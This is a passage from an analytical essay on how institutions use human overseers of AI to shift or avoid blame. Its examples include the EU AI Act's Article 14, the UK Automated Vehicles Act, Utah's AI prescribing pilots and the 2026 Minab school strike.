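The setting also differs from a hospital's. Everyone had seen how often the algorithm failed and could see that it performed about as well as a person, so trusting it was hardly reckless. The victims lost a little money, and no company had sold the algorithm. Feier and colleagues call their result a first indication.

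If the effect does hold for institutions, lenient judgement of AI could lead them to adopt a dangerous system, whereas the problem in the model is that harsh judgement can keep a safe one out. Suppose the blame cost of AI alone were 0.2 instead of 2. An institution choosing between a human alone and AI alone would then prefer the AI even if it made 140 errors to the human's 100, since 140 × 0.7 is 98.

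People can also shift blame by delegating to other people. Feier and colleagues cite experiments in which this worked, in one case even though the other person was effectively powerless. If it works for institutions, a hospital could reduce the blame it receives by having a nurse approve every ranking, even if the nurse cannot realistically check any of them. In their own experiment, however, participants who delegated to a human saw no such benefit.

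### Blame avoidance in public agencies

The best-known argument that institutions do use overseers in this way comes from Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies nonetheless make a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt, he argues, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability when it does harm.

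In one of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed poor detective work. In another, Austria's public employment service designed an algorithm to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work and left caseworkers to correct its mistakes.

The chief had a point, since a match is only a lead and the detectives should have checked it. But his explanation drew attention away from the department's decision to use the technology. Neither example shows that an agency kept humans involved so that it would have someone to blame. An agency may sincerely believe that its staff will catch mistakes, and realize only after an error that it can blame them.

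Nobody seems to have studied whether hospitals do the same. A good test would be whether hospitals that learn the AI does better alone are more likely to keep a human approver where lawsuits are more expensive.

Institutions can also avoid blame by having no identifiable overseer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. The system denied someone food, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility. Such an arrangement could attract very little blame, particularly if the people it harms are poor and unlikely to be heard.

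### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon restrict how much autonomy institutions can give high-risk AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains.

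The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage systems for emergency patients, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already have to pass safety checks, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that Article 14 requires a human who can override the system, but that this person need not be present for each decision. A hospital could therefore have its nurse in the loop or on the loop, but could not leave her out altogether. People blamed the nurse about equally in the two permitted arrangements.

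In the model, Article 14 removes the option of using AI alone. With the original figures this changes nothing, because the hospital keeps the nurse anyway. If the blame cost of AI alone fell below 0.7, the hospital would want to switch to that safer system, and the rule would lead to deaths by preventing the switch. If the nurse does cut errors to 30, the same rule protects patients by stopping the hospital from removing her to save her salary.

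An overseer's effectiveness is also hard to check. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that a regulator can't verify an overseer's ability to override any better than a client can. An inspector can quickly confirm that the nurse is nominally in control, but to find out whether she would notice a wrong ranking, someone has to slip wrong rankings into her queue and count how many she corrects. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting false images of weapons.

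Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, but this awareness may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, and argues that oversight depends first on how an organisation arranges the work and then on what is on the screen.

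### Replies to Green

One reply to Green is that good oversight may be possible even if existing oversight is bad. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges evidence that people may be ineffective supervisors, but looks for the conditions under which they do better. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) describes research that groups these conditions into the system's technical design, the overseer's characteristics and the circumstances in which the overseer works. On this view, if a nurse misses mistakes because she has ten seconds per patient, the hospital should redesign her job.

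This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to give up on human oversight, but it is less effective against Green's proposal. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. If oversight works only under certain conditions, there is good reason to make agencies show that they have met them. In the model, the institution would have to find out whether its overseer brings the errors to 60 or to 30.

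A weak overseer is better than none if the institution would have used the algorithm anyway. If she catches one mistake in ten and adds none of her own, patients are slightly safer, and they have someone to appeal to. But the public can end up worse off if the institution adopts the algorithm because it expects oversight to work. Suppose an agency's staff make 100 errors a year and an algorithm would make 120. The agency adopts the algorithm only because it assumes that a human approver will catch half of the mistakes. If she catches only five, the agency makes 115 errors a year, 15 more than its staff made.

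The demand for evidence also has a drawback. A two-year review delays good algorithms along with bad ones, and the people who make the existing 100 errors rarely have to justify themselves in the same way.

### The person in the driving seat under British law

The United Kingdom has tried to stop companies from shifting blame onto human users. Its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person who is in a position to control a self-driving vehicle but is not controlling it. The role applies only while a self-driving feature authorised by the government is on.

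Under *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the part of the Act that deals with offences, a user-in-charge does not commit an offence because of how the vehicle drives. The company behind the feature, usually the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for that, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The immunity has four main exceptions:

- The vehicle has told the user to take over, and the time allowed for this has run out.
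- The user has walked away from a vehicle that is illegally parked.
- The vehicle has used a toll road without anyone paying.
- The feature is running where it should not, because the user tampered with it or knew that someone else had.

The time allowed for taking over matters most for a driver who gets two seconds' warning but needs five. If the official period is longer than two seconds, this driver could not be guilty of dangerous driving for a crash that happens before the period ends. British law would thus treat effective control as more important than the presence of a steering wheel, but the public seems not to.

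The protection is incomplete. The user still needs a licence and can commit an offence by being drunk. In a criminal trial, the user also has to prove that the feature was on and that the takeover period had not ended, and much of the evidence will presumably be in records that the manufacturer controls. The immunity is from prosecution, so neighbours and newspapers can still blame the user.

These sections did not take effect when the Act passed. Carrilho wrote on the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026 that the government aims to implement the Act in 2027, so it is not yet known how prosecutors or companies will respond to it.

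### Supervised, conditional and driverless cars

Carmakers face a choice similar to the hospital's. Tesla sells supervised systems, Mercedes-Benz has sold a conditionally automated one called Drive Pilot for some motorway traffic, and Waymo runs driverless taxis. The British rules treat these three kinds of system very differently.

| System | What the person must do | Who would answer for bad driving |
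|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Watch the road throughout | The driver |
| Conditional | Take over when the car demands it | The company, until the takeover period ends |
| Driverless | Nothing | The company, with a licensed operator overseeing the journey |

A company that wants to avoid blame has a reason to keep selling a supervised system even when a conditional one would be safer. Suppose the company counts each crash as 0.5 plus b, the blame it expects for that crash, and picks the system with the lower total. The supervised system causes 60 crashes with b at 0.3, for a total of 48, and the conditional system would cause 50. If the driver of the conditional car took much of the blame, b might be 0.4 and the total 45, so the company would sell the safer system. If the law gives the driver immunity and puts the blame on the company, b rises to 0.8 and the total to 65, so the company keeps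 the supervised system, which causes ten more crashes. The immunity is fair to drivers, but it could lead to more crashes.

It also gives carmakers a feature to sell, because a driver who cannot be prosecuted for the car's mistakes can answer emails on the way to work, and may pay several thousand pounds to do so. The Act also sets a demanding standard, requiring authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to 39 Essex's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A company whose system falls short has to keep the driver in charge, regardless of its views on blame.

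There is no direct evidence that any carmaker chose its level of automation to avoid blame. Supervised systems work on more roads with cheaper equipment, and Tesla can sell them to millions of people. Waymo needs expensive cars in carefully mapped cities. These differences are enough to explain why the two companies chose different levels of automation.

Blame can still change an institution's choice after it has been made. The Florida verdict against Tesla suggests that a supervising driver protects carmakers from blame less than they may have hoped. California's freeway ban pushed Waymo towards human supervision, though the company's failed fixes probably mattered more than blame.

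### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has let AI systems prescribe medicines in pilots that reduce physician review as they go on, instead of picking one level of autonomy in advance. The state did this by using its power to temporarily suspend a rule for an individual company.

The company Doctronic has an AI that renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. At first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Later, the AI issues the renewal and a physician reviews it soon afterwards. Finally, physicians check only a random sample. The AI may not prescribe controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one.

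In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it began. It argued that each refill needs a clinical decision, because a patient who keeps renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan and a physician was still checking every renewal, so the pilot was already "operating safely at the standard of care".

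This is a clear case of human approval making an AI system easier to defend. The physician's approval was also a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger that week, but it did not address the concern about later phases, when that approval would end. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) raised this concern in May, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

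A second pilot goes further by allowing Nolla Health's AI to issue *new* prescriptions for acne creams and gels, though not for pills or severe acne. Two accounts of the review stages differ, perhaps because the state's account describes this type of pilot in general.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) | Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* |
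|---|---|---|
| Early | A physician approves each prescription, for 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription |
| Middle | Daily review after the AI has prescribed, for 500 patients | Weekly review after the AI has prescribed |
| Late | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly review of at least 10% |

The early stage can give institutions a rough estimate of how often the AI is wrong, which the model assumes they have but most lack. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Doctronic must now complete 250 renewals in each group of medicines before that group can advance, rather than 250 in total as before. If those 250 contained no serious errors, the true rate for the group could still be as high as about 1.2%.

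Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, but this doesn't prove that the recommendations were right. If the clinicians saw each recommendation before making up their own minds, they may have agreed too easily, as the dermatologists did.

Under an unusual rule from the Utah Office of AI Policy, every prescription must be issued under a physician's licence, and that physician is the prescriber of record even when the AI has acted alone. If physicians reviewed only a 10% sample, they would not see nine of every ten prescriptions issued under their names. A patient who had a bad reaction could easily blame a physician who never saw the prescription.

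Other rules make it harder for the company to shift blame to that doctor. It must insure against malpractice by the AI or cover the losses itself, and it may not broadly disclaim liability in its terms of use. Patients can still sue. The physicians also have some real control, because they set the protocol the AI follows. Whether that control is enough to make the arrangement fair depends on whether they can change or stop the protocol when they see a problem.

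After a serious adverse event, the company has to return to full physician review. This rule is cautious, but it means that the company can lose its autonomy over one bad case, while errors by the approving physicians carry no such penalty. If the AI turned out to be safer without that review, the rule could bring back the less safe arrangement. The state can reasonably answer that it has too few cases to know yet which arrangement is safer.

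Opinions differ on how risky Utah's programme is. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach flawed and urges wariness. Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen described the refill programme as a dangerous first step, while the Stanford physician Lance Downing told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the task was neither especially risky nor impressive. The law firm Hooper Lundy says the incidents reported in the Doctronic pilot have posed at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. This is reassuring about the phase with full review but is much weaker evidence about the safety of the phases without it.

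People may not know which phase they are reading about. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", although in April the state still had a physician approving every renewal. Keeping a human in the loop does little to reduce an institution's blame if the public believes the human has been removed.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that the strike killed at least 123 children. American forces had used Maven, a Palantir system that combines battlefield intelligence and helps find targets.

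The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike, so most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, the officials told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike.

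The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators: US Errors Led to Strike on Iranian School*, relays more of the American reporting. The military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated information.

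Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. He was not reporting the inquiry's findings.

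These accounts are more compatible than they may seem. Maven could have recommended the school as a target, a person could have approved the strike, and both could have relied on a record that other people had failed to correct. The dispute is about who was responsible for noticing the error.

The officials describe a gap that the model's error figures don't show. Suppose that staff and software would each catch 80 of every 100 out-of-date targets if they looked for them. If they check independently, about four get through. If the staff leave the checking to software that wasn't built to do it, all 100 get through, even with a human approver.

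How much blame a person deserves for giving final approval depends heavily on what that person could see. An officer who had the 2018 images on the screen and ignored them deserves a great deal of blame. If the officer saw only that the database listed the target as military, and had no time to look further, more of the blame belongs to whoever left the 2019 correction in a separate system, cut the staff who might have found it, or set the pace of the strikes.

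Armies have strong moral and legal reasons to require human approval before killing people, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the United States required it in order to have someone to blame. But the approval could still give it someone to blame. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, according to ifeng. CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The longer such findings stay secret, the more easily each party can blame the part of the process that someone else controlled.
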